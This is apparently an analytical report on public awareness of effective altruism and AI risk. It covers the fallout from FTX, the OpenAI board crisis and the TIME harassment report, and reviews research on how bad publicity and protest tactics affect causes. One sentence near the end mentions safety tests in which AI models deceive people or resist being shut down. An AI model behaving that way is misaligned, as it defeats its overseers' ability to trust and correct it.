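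Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polls, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then change very fast. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning Roe v. Wade was unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. Some people may also have called extinction "likely" without much thought, or had in mind a date centuries away. Others may see nothing a politician could do about it. Pollsters could help tell these groups apart by asking when people expect extinction and whether any law could prevent it.

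AI also ranks low outside the United States. In June 2025, surveys by Trippenbach and colleagues in five countries found that people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The researchers think campaigners can reach people through mental health and unemployment because AI overlaps with both problems.

Polls about AI alone give a very different impression. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. But respondents could rate any number of goals very important, and most gave several that rating. The 6% figure is more sobering for a campaign like MIRI's.

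Politicians also currently have little to gain from the issue. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but his opponents hadn't benefited. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

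## How many people know effective altruism, and what scandal did to its reputation

In spring 2025, only about 1% of American adults could clearly describe effective altruism, even after a bestseller, the conviction of the movement's most famous donor and a boardroom crisis at OpenAI. The scandals hurt its reputation far more among people who already belonged to the movement or gave money through it than among the general public.

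### Awareness from 2022 to 2025

Rethink Priorities has repeatedly measured American adults' awareness of effective altruism since 2022. Each time, it checked their explanations of the term against a "permissive" standard and a "stringent" one.

| When | Adults surveyed | Claim to have heard of it | Pass permissive check | Pass stringent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
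| October 2023 | – | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% |

The figures in the last row come from *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025). All four surveys predate the Trump administration's attacks, which began in September 2026, so they don't show how many people know of the movement now.

The fall in the table is more likely to come from a change in how the researchers measured awareness than from Americans forgetting about effective altruism just as newspapers wrote about it most. The researchers recruited the 2022 sample through Prolific, whose members regularly take surveys for pay and may know more about topics like effective altruism than other people do. They warned at the time that even the 2.6% was probably too high and that the true figure might be nearer 2%. The October 2023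 survey was imprecise, with a range of 13% to 20% for claimed awareness. The safest reading is that awareness was very low throughout and did not rise much after FTX collapsed.

One reader thought even the stringent 2022 estimate was far too high, and guessed that the true figure was 0.1% of Americans. The reader doubted that six million people could have heard of the movement when the EA Forum had only thousands of participants. Rethink Priorities replied that 0.1% would mean one moderately engaged effective altruist for every 50 people who had heard of the movement. The true ratio is probably much lower, because most people who hear of a movement don't join it.

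Surveys without such checks give very different answers. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, 22% said they were "familiar with effective altruism", about twenty times the stringent estimate from that October. Anyone who relied on YouGov's figure would overestimate how well known the movement was and how much money was worth spending to defend its public reputation.

Bankman-Fried is much better known than the movement he supported. In the 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 20% of American adults would say they had heard of him and 16% that they had heard of FTX, compared with 6% for GiveWell and 4% for Open Philanthropy. The figure for MacAskill was 1–2%, about the same as for a person the researchers had invented. It had been 2.1% in April 2022, four months before the magazine profiles and the launch of his book, so the publicity had no visible effect on how many Americans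 recognised his name. This isn't very surprising, because even 200,000 American readers would be less than 0.1% of adults.

In 2025, men were two to three times as likely as women to know effective altruism. Awareness was highest among people aged 25 to 45 and rose with income and education. In 2022, 11.7% of people with a graduate degree met the permissive standard, against 3.7% of those whose education ended with high school. Since highly educated people staff most foundations, newspapers and government offices, a scandal could harm the movement considerably without affecting the national average.

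### What people who know it think of it

Most people who know of effective altruism view it positively. In 2025, 65–70% of them did, depending on how strictly awareness was defined, and 20–28% viewed it negatively. *Pulse 2024* found similar views under the permissive definition (70% positive, 22% negative), but less favorable ones under the stringent definition (51% positive, 38% negative).

The movement's reputation in the stringent group seems to have recovered between the two surveys, but a handful of people could account for the whole change. The 2024 percentages correspond to 20 positive and 15 negative answers out of 39. Without the nine critics who mentioned FTX unprompted, the count would be 20 positive and six negative out of 30, or 67% to 20%, which is close to the 2025 result.

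In 2025 Rethink Priorities also found that, among people who met the stringent standard for knowing effective altruism, those who had heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who hadn't. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.008), but it doesn't prove that FTX caused the lower ratings. People who have heard of FTX may follow the news more closely and have seen other criticisms, while people who haven't may have learned about effective altruism from a friend in the movement.

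The researchers gave everyone who hadn't heard of effective altruism a short, friendly description. It mentioned comparing charities by how much good they do per dollar, and causes including global poverty, factory farming and AI. Of these people, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively, which was slightly worse than in 2024. The share responding positively fell most among Republicans, from 59% to 50%, and fell from 73% to 67% among Democrats.

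FTX is unlikely to explain that fall, because it went bankrupt well before either survey and these respondents didn't know of effective altruism, the movement it had supported. Ideas such as helping the global poor may have become more partisan after President Trump took office between the two surveys, but the researchers did not test this.

### The public after FTX

West (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, concluded that the collapse hadn't changed feelings about the movement much overall. He was then interim head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he had a reason to want that result. But he was not a supporter of Bankman-Fried's business. He had worked at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, and quit in early 2018 along with about half the staff (West, 2023, *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*).

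Rethink Priorities surveyed the public before FTX collapsed and again in February and March 2023. Among people aware of effective altruism, attitudes stayed positive and may have improved, and about 99% of them did not mention FTX. Researchers also interviewed students between November 2022 and February 2023, in the months after the collapse. Of the 233 who had encountered effective altruism, 13 brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023, organisers of student groups rated their worry about how their campus saw them at 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, both to say they had noticed no effect.

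One objection is that the interviewers missed students' concerns by asking only what effective altruism means and where they first heard of it. A student who joined a reading group in 2021 and quit in disgust over FTX in 2022 could answer both questions without mentioning FTX. Asking whether students had any concerns about effective altruism would have revealed more.

The 99% figure is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey, in which nine of the 73 people (12%) who passed either awareness check mentioned FTX. Bankman-Fried's trial and conviction in autumn 2023 may have led more people to associate effective altruism with FTX. Alternatively, the earlier figure may have included people who said they knew of effective altruism but didn't. In that case it is much less reassuring, because people who don't know what effective altruism is won't connect it with Bankman-Fried.

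Still, West was surely right about the public as a whole. About 98% of adults had no opinion of effective altruism before the scandal, so they couldn't think worse of it afterward. West also reported hearing that people who work in policy were unusually spooked, which he thought plausible, but no survey of officials or their staff seems to have checked this.

### Donors

The effect on small donors is much easier to see. EA Funds takes donations from the public and passes them on as grants in the movement's main cause areas. From its start in 2017 until FTX collapsed, it had more donors every month than in the same month a year earlier. That ended in December 2022, and by early 2023 the number of donors was about 10% lower than a year before. By September it was about 20% lower than a year before, and the lowest for any month since November 2020.

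The best evidence of the scandal's effect comes from December 2022, the month after FTX went bankrupt on November 11. Many people give at the end of the year, and over the previous five years EA Funds had averaged 36% more donors in December than in November. In 2022 the rise was only 6%, which left EA Funds with 22% fewer December donors than the usual pattern would have brought. This happened before smaller outreach budgets could have had much effect.

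The amounts donated are weaker evidence. In the first nine months of 2023, people gave 23% less through EA Funds than in the same months of 2022, and 57% less than in 2021. These figures imply that giving had already fallen by about 44% between the same months of 2021 and 2022, before anyone knew about the fraud. Giving was exceptionally high in 2021, and a few very large gifts can swing the total. In September 2023, for example, one of the funds raised $432,000, almost as much as in the previous eight months combined. The FTX scandal therefore did not halve donations, although the loss of donors was real.

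New Giving What We Can pledges fell even more sharply, by about 70% in 2023. The fall was about as large excluding January, when the lack of a pledge drive may have reduced sign-ups. Pledging a tenth of one's income for life is a much bigger commitment to the movement's ideas than making a single gift, so it makes sense that the scandal hurt pledges more.

Large donors' reactions varied more. According to West, who relied on what fundraisers had told him, a couple became more cautious about funding movement-building, a few gave more to make up for the lost FTX money, and most carried on as before. He guessed that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered.

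### Members and recruits

Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed 1,312 members of the movement in December 2022. On average, members rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before FTX collapsed. Of those surveyed, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% said they were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly. A quarter said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's principles, while 58% had concerns about its central organisations.

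Effective altruists disagreed about whether a half-point drop was large. Some pointed out that people who are very unhappy with a community leave it and stop answering its surveys, so satisfaction rarely falls below seven, and half a point is a large part of the usual range. Among 951 people who rated their satisfaction before and after the scandal, 43% gave a lower rating afterwards, 53% the same and 4% a higher one. Most of the decreases were of a single point. This suggests that many people were disappointed but few turned against the community altogether.

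The survey was also taken before members learned, in the following months, of other scandals and of allegations that leaders had been warned about Bankman-Fried. West expected satisfaction to gradually return towards its old level, but the average in the next survey, a year later, was 6.77, down from 6.99 just after the collapse. That survey had only 398 respondents, however, and in the larger 2024 survey the average was back up to 7.11, not far below the 7.26 of 2020.

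Part of that recovery may come from turnover in membership. In the 2024 survey, people who had joined that year rated their satisfaction at 7.55 on average, compared with 6.25 for those who had joined before 2010. The newcomers could read about FTX before joining, so the scandal can't have disillusioned them. If dissatisfied longtime members leave and more satisfied newcomers replace them, average satisfaction rises even if nobody changes their mind.

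In the survey of members from December 2023 and January 2024, 31% said they had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Over the previous year, 39% had become less engaged and 29% more engaged. Very few had stopped donating (3%) or working on the movement's projects (4%). Again, people who had left entirely were unlikely to answer. Hiding the name is one way the scandal hurt the movement, and it could also make the damage last, because outsiders keep hearing about Bankman-Fried and hear less about the members they would like.

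Recruitment also suffered, although the scandal brought many visitors to effectivealtruism.org. The site's home page had 10,000 to 20,000 views a month for most of the five years to July 2022. Monthly views reached about 50,000 that October, probably because of MacAskill's book, and nearly doubled in November. But the introductory page, for people who wanted to learn more, had its lowest traffic since 2017 in the months before October 2023. Its traffic may have been falling since early 2022, so FTX might not be the only cause.

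Search terms may explain why the extra visitors were worth so little. In early 2022, one of the 19 top Google searches related to effective altruism was clearly negative. By summer 2023, eight of the top 19 were, including "effective altruism cult", and four of those eight concerned FTX. Total search volume had already returned to normal by March.

The movement's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150, but 80,000 Hours did better, with a dip in early 2023. A member of its outreach staff described the wider pattern as a return to normal growth after an unusual boom. The effective altruist who had compiled the weaker figures replied that booms usually fade gradually, whereas several of these measures had gone from fast growth to none, or to decline, just as FTX collapsed. Another added that the huge interest in AI that ChatGPT created in 2023 should have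 brought in many recruits and, if so, the flat numbers understate the damage.

This is a good objection, but 80,000 Hours had three people working on outreach and paid for advertising, so its better results could mean that effort mattered more than reputation. Nobody has separated the two. Monthly counts of newsletter cancellations and new sign-ups would help. Many cancellations would suggest that readers were disgusted, while a shortage of sign-ups could just mean there were fewer advertisements.

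The Centre for Effective Altruism says participation in its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew 20–25% in 2025. In early 2026, MacAskill reported that more than a thousand people had taken the Giving What We Can pledge in the past year, 24% more than the year before. Fifty people took it in one day at a San Francisco conference, compared with 41 in Giving What We Can's first year.

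A programme that starts growing again may still be smaller than it would have been without the scandal. Suppose it had 1,000 participants in 2022 and would otherwise have grown by 20% a year, reaching 1,728 by 2025. If it instead shrank by 5% in each of two years and then grew by 22%, it would have had 1,101 participants, a record but 36% fewer than it would have had without the scandal. The actual loss depends on how long the boom of 2022 would have continued if FTX hadn't collapsed, and Bankman-Fried's money funded some of that boom.

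### Whether people form a reputation only when they need one

OpenAI's board did not publicly explain why it dismissed Altman in November 2023, so journalists looked for a reason. Many settled on the effective altruist principles that some board members reportedly held. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla wrote in The Information that the board members' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back AI's benefits. Semafor ran the headline "The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy". The Wall Street Journal called the affair, which came weeks after Bankman-Fried's conviction, "another blow" to the movement.

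The press also published other views. An entrepreneur quoted in the Financial Times called the board "incredibly principled and brave" for confronting Altman. The Economist concluded that company structures are a bad way to police technology and that elected governments should do it.

West told fellow effective altruists that it was hard to predict which of these stories would prevail, and that the typical news story changes almost nothing because people's attention spans are very short. Bankman-Fried's trial the month before had produced less press about the movement than West had expected, and he thought the OpenAI crisis might pass in the same way.

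Another effective altruist answered that "reputation is lazily-evaluated", borrowing a programming term for values that are worked out only when needed. On this view, a random person has no opinion of effective altruism, and surveys will correctly show this. But once effective altruists do something that affects that person, such as dismissing a popular chief executive, the person looks them up and finds FTX. The critic pointed out that articles about the OpenAI crisis still mentioned the fraud a year after it happened, and that Wikipedia's article on effective altruism mentioned Bankman-Fried eleven times.

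West replied that frequent mentions of FTX didn't show that anyone had changed their mind, and that a recent editor of the Wikipedia article seemed unfriendly to the movement. The second reply doesn't help him much, because readers usually don't check who wrote an article, and an unfriendly one can still shape their opinion.

West and the critic can both be right, because they are partly talking about different things. West means the opinions people already hold, which surveys measure, while the critic means the opinions people would form if they had to. A charity collecting small gifts from strangers may only need to consider existing opinions, but the opinions people would form matter more to an organisation that wants a senator's help, because the senator's staff will look it up before the meeting.

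One test of the critic's view is whether reports on unrelated events go on mentioning FTX for years, even as the public forgets it. People had begun to forget by 2025, when Rethink Priorities found that awareness of FTX had fallen three percentage points since the previous summer and awareness of Bankman-Fried had fallen two. Old articles remain available, though, and Netflix's series has since reminded people of the story. But if new articles about effective altruists gradually stop mentioning Bankman-Fried, what people find when they look up the movement will improve too.

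An experiment could measure this hidden reputation directly. Rethink Priorities already gives people who haven't heard of effective altruism a friendly description and asks what they think. 57% like the description, but that is a best case because few people will ever learn about the movement that way. For a random half of the people surveyed, Rethink Priorities could add a sentence saying that the movement's best-known donor went to prison for fraud. A better test would tell people that effective altruists are funding a group that wants to advise their senator, let them search the web for five minutes, and ask whether the senator should meet with the group.

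The OpenAI affair may have most damaged effective altruism's reputation among people who make deals with its members. One effective altruist worried that people who had followed both stories would conclude that anyone in the movement might break an agreement if breaking it seemed to do enough good. Neither story proves this about effective altruists in general, and OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive. But a slight suspicion is enough for someone choosing a business partner or board member to prefer another candidate, without explaining why.

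A counterargument is that people overestimate how much others dislike their group, because losing status feels dangerous. Effective altruists who read every hostile post about themselves are likely to think everyone else reads those posts too. In a survey a few weeks after the OpenAI crisis, only 4% of members who explained their dissatisfaction called the crisis a very important reason for it. But the survey result describes members' views, and the critic was worried about the views of powerful outsiders.

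### TIME's report on sexual harassment

On February 3, 2023, less than three months after FTX went bankrupt, TIME published *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023), which reported that seven women connected to effective altruism had experienced harassment, coercion and sexual assault within the community. The headline included the phrase "toxic culture". In a milder headline that appears when people share the link, critics see a "hostile culture for women".

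Seven accounts can't show how common abuse is in a movement of thousands, or whether it is more common than in universities or technology companies. The accounts are still serious, because the women say the movement failed them, and a low average rate of abuse wouldn't address that complaint.

More bad news followed, about a prominent member's sexual misconduct and how the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team had handled it. At the end of 2023, the Centre had Rethink Priorities survey members about harassment. The survey was sensible because it could reach people who would never talk to a reporter, but it came ten months after the article and could not easily reach women who had already left.

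Members of the movement mention the TIME report less than FTX. Among the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction in the survey of late 2023, 3% named harassment scandals as very important, against 13% for FTX. However, 19% named problems with diversity, fairness or inclusion as very important, and 38% mentioned them at any level of importance, more than any other subject. Some of those people may have been thinking of the TIME report. A few of their comments, about 2% of all responses, objected that the movement gives these issues too much attention.

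If the article had turned women away from the community, the gap in satisfaction between men and other members should have widened. In 2024, men's average satisfaction was 7.24 and everyone else's was 6.88, almost exactly the same gap as in the previous round, in 2022. This is weak evidence that the article did no lasting damage among women who stayed. The comparison doesn't cover women who left or who decided not to join after reading the article.

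Women outside the movement don't seem to have heard about the report. In 2025, women who didn't know of effective altruism liked its description slightly more than the population as a whole did. The report also doesn't explain women's low awareness of the movement. Women were already less likely than men to know of it in 2022, and an article about the treatment of women would, if anything, make more women aware of it.

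A woman deciding whether to take a job at an effective altruist organisation is quite likely to search for what it is like to work there, and TIME's article may be among the first things she finds. If she then turns the job down, the movement has lost a recruit, but she has learned something she had good reason to want to know, and the remedy is to make the organisation safer.

### Coverage, lost money and the fraud itself

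When effective altruists say that "FTX" damaged the movement, they often group together at least three events: a crime in which customers lost an estimated $8–10 billion, the loss of one of the movement's two richest donors, and widespread press coverage. Finding out whether the coverage itself did harm requires separating its effects from those of the crime and the lost donor.

Some of the later decline came directly from the loss of money. Grants that the Future Fund had promised never arrived, and groups that lost them could hold fewer events and buy fewer advertisements. The 2023 conference in Berlin, for example, had a smaller budget than the year before and had to limit attendance, so the drop in attendance there is weak evidence about the movement's reputation.

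Small donors are a better test, because someone giving $50 to EA Funds doesn't depend on Bankman-Fried's money. Losing his funding should have encouraged them to give more, since effective altruists try to give where others don't, and good projects had suddenly lost their funding. Some large donors did give more for this reason. The number of small donors fell anyway, which suggests that distrust outweighed the new need, although falling cryptocurrency prices and technology shares may also have left some of them with less to give.

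It is harder to separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the fraud itself. Many donors first heard of the fraud from the news, but they would have been angry however they heard. Members could read about it in detail on the movement's own forum, where some also complained that leaders, citing legal advice, had gone quiet. Their loss of trust therefore came partly from the fraud and partly from the leaders' silence, and perhaps little from newspapers. The public, which had no source except the media, hardly changed its opinion.

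Journalists could choose how closely to tie the fraud to effective altruism. They could have written only about a cryptocurrency trader who stole from customers. A New York Times article from November 2022 treated the movement largely as a casualty, with charities scrambling to replace their grants, but also reported that its members were asking whether they had helped improve Bankman-Fried's reputation. Researchers could show each person one of two reports of his conviction, identical except that only one mentions effective altruism, and then ask everyone to rate several movements and charities. The difference in ratings between the two groups would be the effect of the link alone, at least among people who have just read about it.

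Effective altruists disagreed about whether it was fair to link the movement to Bankman-Fried. Some blamed his character and saw the movement as a victim, since he had deceived them along with everyone else. Others compared the movement to an investor that had risked perhaps a billion dollars' worth of money, time and reputation on him without checking him properly. The second view fits the press history better, because effective altruists had been glad to appear beside him in admiring profiles while he was rich, and reporters took their angle from those profiles when he was arrested.

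## Whether bad publicity harms a cause, judged from other movements

Bad publicity usually lowers people's opinion of whoever receives it, but it can help an obscure cause by making people aware of it. Nobody has studied this properly for effective altruism or AI safety. The best evidence is about novels, civil rights protests, climate activists and charities, and some of it applies to these two movements much better than the rest.

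### Bad reviews of unknown novels

In *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010) tracked weekly American sales of 244 hardcover novels released between 2001 and 2003 and reviewed by the New York Times. They left out unreviewed books because the newspaper may choose to review books that would have sold well anyway. For each novel, they measured how much sales rose or fell just after the review, relative to their earlier trend.

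| Author's previous books | Change in sales after a good review | Change in sales after a bad review |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | +41% | +45% |
| Two to nine | +32% | +15% |
| Ten or more | +52% | −15% |

One newcomer's novel, *Fierce People*, got a thoroughly bad review, and its sales more than quadrupled.

These figures are imprecise. The margin of error around the 45% rise ranges from a 2% fall to more than a doubling. The 15% fall is based on only 23 books, and the true effect could be a small rise. The evidence that new and established authors differ is stronger, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

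Berger and colleagues then ran experiments to find out why a bad review might help. They gave 252 people a good or bad review of either a John Grisham thriller that was about to come out or a novel that didn't exist. People asked straight away preferred the well-reviewed book in both cases. Others did a long series of unrelated tasks first. For them, the review still affected opinions of the Grisham thriller but not of the invented novel. Apparently they remembered hearing of the invented novel but forgot that it was supposed to be bad.

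Hostile articles may not help effective altruism, even though it looks as obscure as the unknown novelist, with about 1% of Americans able to describe it. Berger and colleagues discuss earlier research on Amazon's customer reviews, which found that bad reviews lower sales even of obscure books. Shoppers who see the reviews have already found the book, so a review can't make them aware of it, and they have no time to forget what it said.

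People deciding whether to join or work with a movement look it up first, so they behave more like Amazon's shoppers. This fits what happened after FTX collapsed, when more people visited effective altruism's home page but fewer donated or pledged.

Movements also have opponents, which novels don't. Someone put off a novel by a bad review just doesn't buy it, which does the author no harm, but someone who dislikes a movement can vote against what it wants. And effective altruism is already as familiar to its own donors, and to congressional staff who work on AI, as Grisham is to readers, so a hostile article can only do harm with those groups.

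### Marches, riots and rain

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied how Black-led protests in the United States affected voting in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. Hardly anyone sees a protest in person, so most of its effect has to come through the news. Wasow therefore counted a county as exposed if, in the two years before an election, a protest had taken place within 100 miles, roughly the distance at which local media might cover it. The protest had to have at least ten participants or ten arrests, depending on the data.

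In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the vote share of the Democrats, then the party more sympathetic to civil rights, by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which the protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

But riots may have broken out in places where white voters were already leaving the Democrats for some other reason. To rule this out, Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people indoors and doesn't depend on how a county votes. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on April 4, 1968, there were 137 violent protests, about 95% of them within a week. Wasow estimated how much rain that week reduced the chance of violence near each county, then used only the violence predicted from rainfall to explain how the county voted in November. By this method, nearby violence lowered the Democratic vote by 5.6 to 7.9 points.

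The method would fail if, for example, dry counties were turning Republican anyway. In that case, rain at other times in April should also have predicted the vote. Wasow checked the days before the assassination and the period from April 11 to 30, when few people were rioting, and found no significant relationship between rain and the vote in either.

Wasow also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without that April's riots, assuming the riots had cost the Democrats about two percentage points in nearby counties. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

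The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The rainfall estimates are more than three times as large as the 1.6 to 1.8 points found by simply comparing counties near the same riots with other counties. Weather systems also cover whole regions, so hundreds of neighbouring counties got much the same rain and provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

Both nonviolent and violent protests got attention. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. During the riots of August 1967, 41% named crime and disorder. The riots drew attention to disorder, and voters who worried about it wanted more policing. Nonviolent protests did best when the police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, because the news was then about how the authorities treated them.

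Wasow's numbers are a poor guide to AI. In an article by Blei, the political scientist Ryan Enos warned that racial politics today are broadly different and that the destruction of the 1960s was far greater than that of recent riots. Also, nearly every voter had an opinion on civil rights. The tendency of news about a violent act to focus on the violence probably does apply to AI. When someone firebombs an AI executive's house, people talk about security and extremism and learn little about whether AI is dangerous.

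### What disruption does to the people who cause it

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protests and said how much they supported the movement behind them. The experiments had 3,399 participants, according to Psyciencia, a psychology website. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. The protesters either behaved moderately or took extreme actions such as blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six experiments, extreme protests reduced support for the movement. Participants thought the extreme actions were immoral and felt less connected to the activists, so they identified with them less.

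The actions that draw attention to an activist group and put pressure on institutions can also make people dislike the group. A group that nobody has heard of may have to choose between being disliked and being ignored.

Researchers agree less about whether the damage reaches the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports the largest experiment, with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. Reading about the extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger reductions for more extreme protests.

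Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on two smaller studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in the UK. They found that extreme protests put people off the activists, but found no evidence that the protests reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. The French result deserves more weight, because a study of 511 people can easily miss a small effect.

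The harm may also be brief. In 2023 the British group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, the country's biggest horse race. Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that the disruption drew much more public attention to the group's cause and had mixed effects on attitudes. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive protests can worsen attitudes to animals in the short term, but cites newer research suggesting that this backlash doesn't last. If so, experiments that measure attitudes minutes after people read about a protest will overstate the long-term damage.

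### Radicals who make their neighbours look reasonable

Most movements contain several groups, which may use different tactics, such as breaking the law or lobbying politicians. Researchers call the more extreme groups a movement's radical flank. A radical flank could make moderate groups look sensible by comparison, or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. One was moderate, and its description never changed. The other had either moderate or radical aims, and used either moderate tactics, such as marches, or radical ones, such as throwing stones at the cars of oil company employees.

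Radical tactics hurt the group that used them but helped the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group used radical tactics, and 5.01 when it didn't. In the climate experiment, the figures were 73 and 69 out of 100. Participants were also somewhat more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events, and their support for the wider cause didn't fall. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

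But radical aims made almost no difference to support for the moderate group. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders judge what activists are like more by their actions than by their stated aims.

Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easier to see. News readers often hear about one group months after the other, and by then may remember only that "climate activists" threw stones. Simpson and colleagues also expected the benefit to shrink, or even become harmful, if opponents persuaded the public that the radicals and moderates were one group.

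Protests by Just Stop Oil, a group that wants an end to new fossil fuel projects in Britain, allowed a test outside the laboratory. For a week in November 2022, its members stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, knew the dates in advance and had the polling firm YouGov question 1,415 people just before the campaign and again just after it. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

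The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise alone is weak evidence of an effect, because the annual United Nations climate conference, COP27, began during the same fortnight. Better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew the most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007).

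Those people may simply have been following the climate news more closely. Social Change Lab replied that people who read more about COP27 should also have become more supportive of climate policies, but the people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil did not. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, since an article about a protest might mention Friends of the Earth without saying much about policy.

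Even if the protests caused the change, the effect was small. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives a rise in support of about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point average rise. COP27 or something else would have to explain the rest.

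The survey also found tentative evidence of harm. Among people who started with little sympathy for Friends of the Earth, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with less support for climate policies, while among sympathisers it tended to go with more. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared different people, but it could have been chance when they tracked the same people over the fortnight.

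### How these findings fit together

The studies seem to contradict each other partly because they measure different things. Berger and colleagues measured purchases, Feinberg and colleagues measured opinions of the activists who misbehaved, and Simpson and colleagues measured opinions of another group in the same movement.

The number of people who like a cause depends on how many know of it and what share of them like it. Suppose a wave of hostile coverage hits two causes, one obscure and one famous. The starting figures for the obscure cause are close to those for effective altruism in 2025, and the other figures are invented.

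| Out of 10,000 adults | Know the cause | Like it | Dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure cause, before | 100 | 65 | 25 |
| Obscure cause, after | 500 | 150 | 250 |
| Famous cause, before | 9,000 | 5,850 | 2,250 |
| Famous cause, after | 9,200 | 5,520 | 2,760 |

Among people who have heard of the obscure cause, approval has fallen from 65% to 30%, as Feinberg and colleagues would predict. But so many more people have now heard of it that more than twice as many like it, which fits what Berger and colleagues would predict. Almost everyone had already heard of the famous cause, so bad publicity only loses it supporters.

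Whether the obscure cause is better off depends on what it needs. A charity looking for donors has 85 more people to ask. A campaign for a new law is worse off, because it used to have 40 more supporters than opponents and now has 100 more opponents than supporters. The same hostile article could therefore help a movement recruit but make its lobbying harder.

The studies still disagree on one point. The French researchers looked for a benefit to a more moderate climate group, as Simpson and colleagues had, but found none. Their experiment was probably large enough to detect one. If they divided the participants evenly, each group had about 1,600 people, which gave them a good chance of detecting a difference of three points on a 100-point scale. The American climate experiment had found a difference of almost four points.

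French readers may see climate groups as more alike, or the benefit may appear only when the descriptions make the contrast between groups very obvious. The British survey supports the American experiments, but Brent Simpson helped write up both, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. A moderate group would be unwise to count on radicals for help.

### Scandals about evidence and scandals about conduct

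Unlike a protest meant to shock people, a scandal exposes something its subjects wanted to hide. In November 2009, hackers released thousands of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and sceptics said the emails showed researchers manipulating data. Several inquiries later cleared the scientists of fraud.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz et al., 2013) compared national surveys of Americans from autumn 2008 and January 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%. The paper concluded that the Climategate emails had contributed to the fall and reduced trust in scientists, but mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans overall still trusted scientists more than any other source on the subject.

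The surveys were more than a year apart, and a deep recession and a change of president came between them, so the emails can't account for all 14 points. Anderegg and Goldsmith (2014) found that web searches suggesting scepticism about climate change rose sharply after the leak, but saw no effect that lasted more than a few months.

The harm from the Oxfam scandal was more limited to Oxfam itself. In February 2018 The Times reported that staff of the British aid charity had paid for sex in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. About 7,000 people cancelled their regular donations within days. But in that year's survey by the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, average trust in charities was 5.5 out of 10, down only slightly from 5.7 in 2016. It had fallen much further between 2014 and 2016, from 6.7 to 5.7, when newspapers were reporting on aggressive fundraising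 by many charities.

So people seem to blame the whole sector when they think the fault is common to it. They also have reason to doubt a cause when the scandal concerns the evidence for it. Most people rely on scientists to measure the climate, so a report that scientists had cheated would give them reason to doubt that the planet was warming. The conduct of Oxfam's staff in Haiti didn't affect whether earthquake victims need help.

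On this reasoning, the FTX fraud should have hurt effective altruism's organisations more than belief in the dangers of AI, because stealing from cryptocurrency customers is unrelated to whether engineers can control AI. Public concern about AI did rise sharply in the months after the fraud. AI safety's equivalent of the climate emails would be a leak suggesting that researchers had rigged the tests in which AI models deceive people or resist being shut down. Even if an inquiry later cleared the researchers, people who already opposed regulation would have a reason to dismiss every such test.

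### PauseAI and Stop AI

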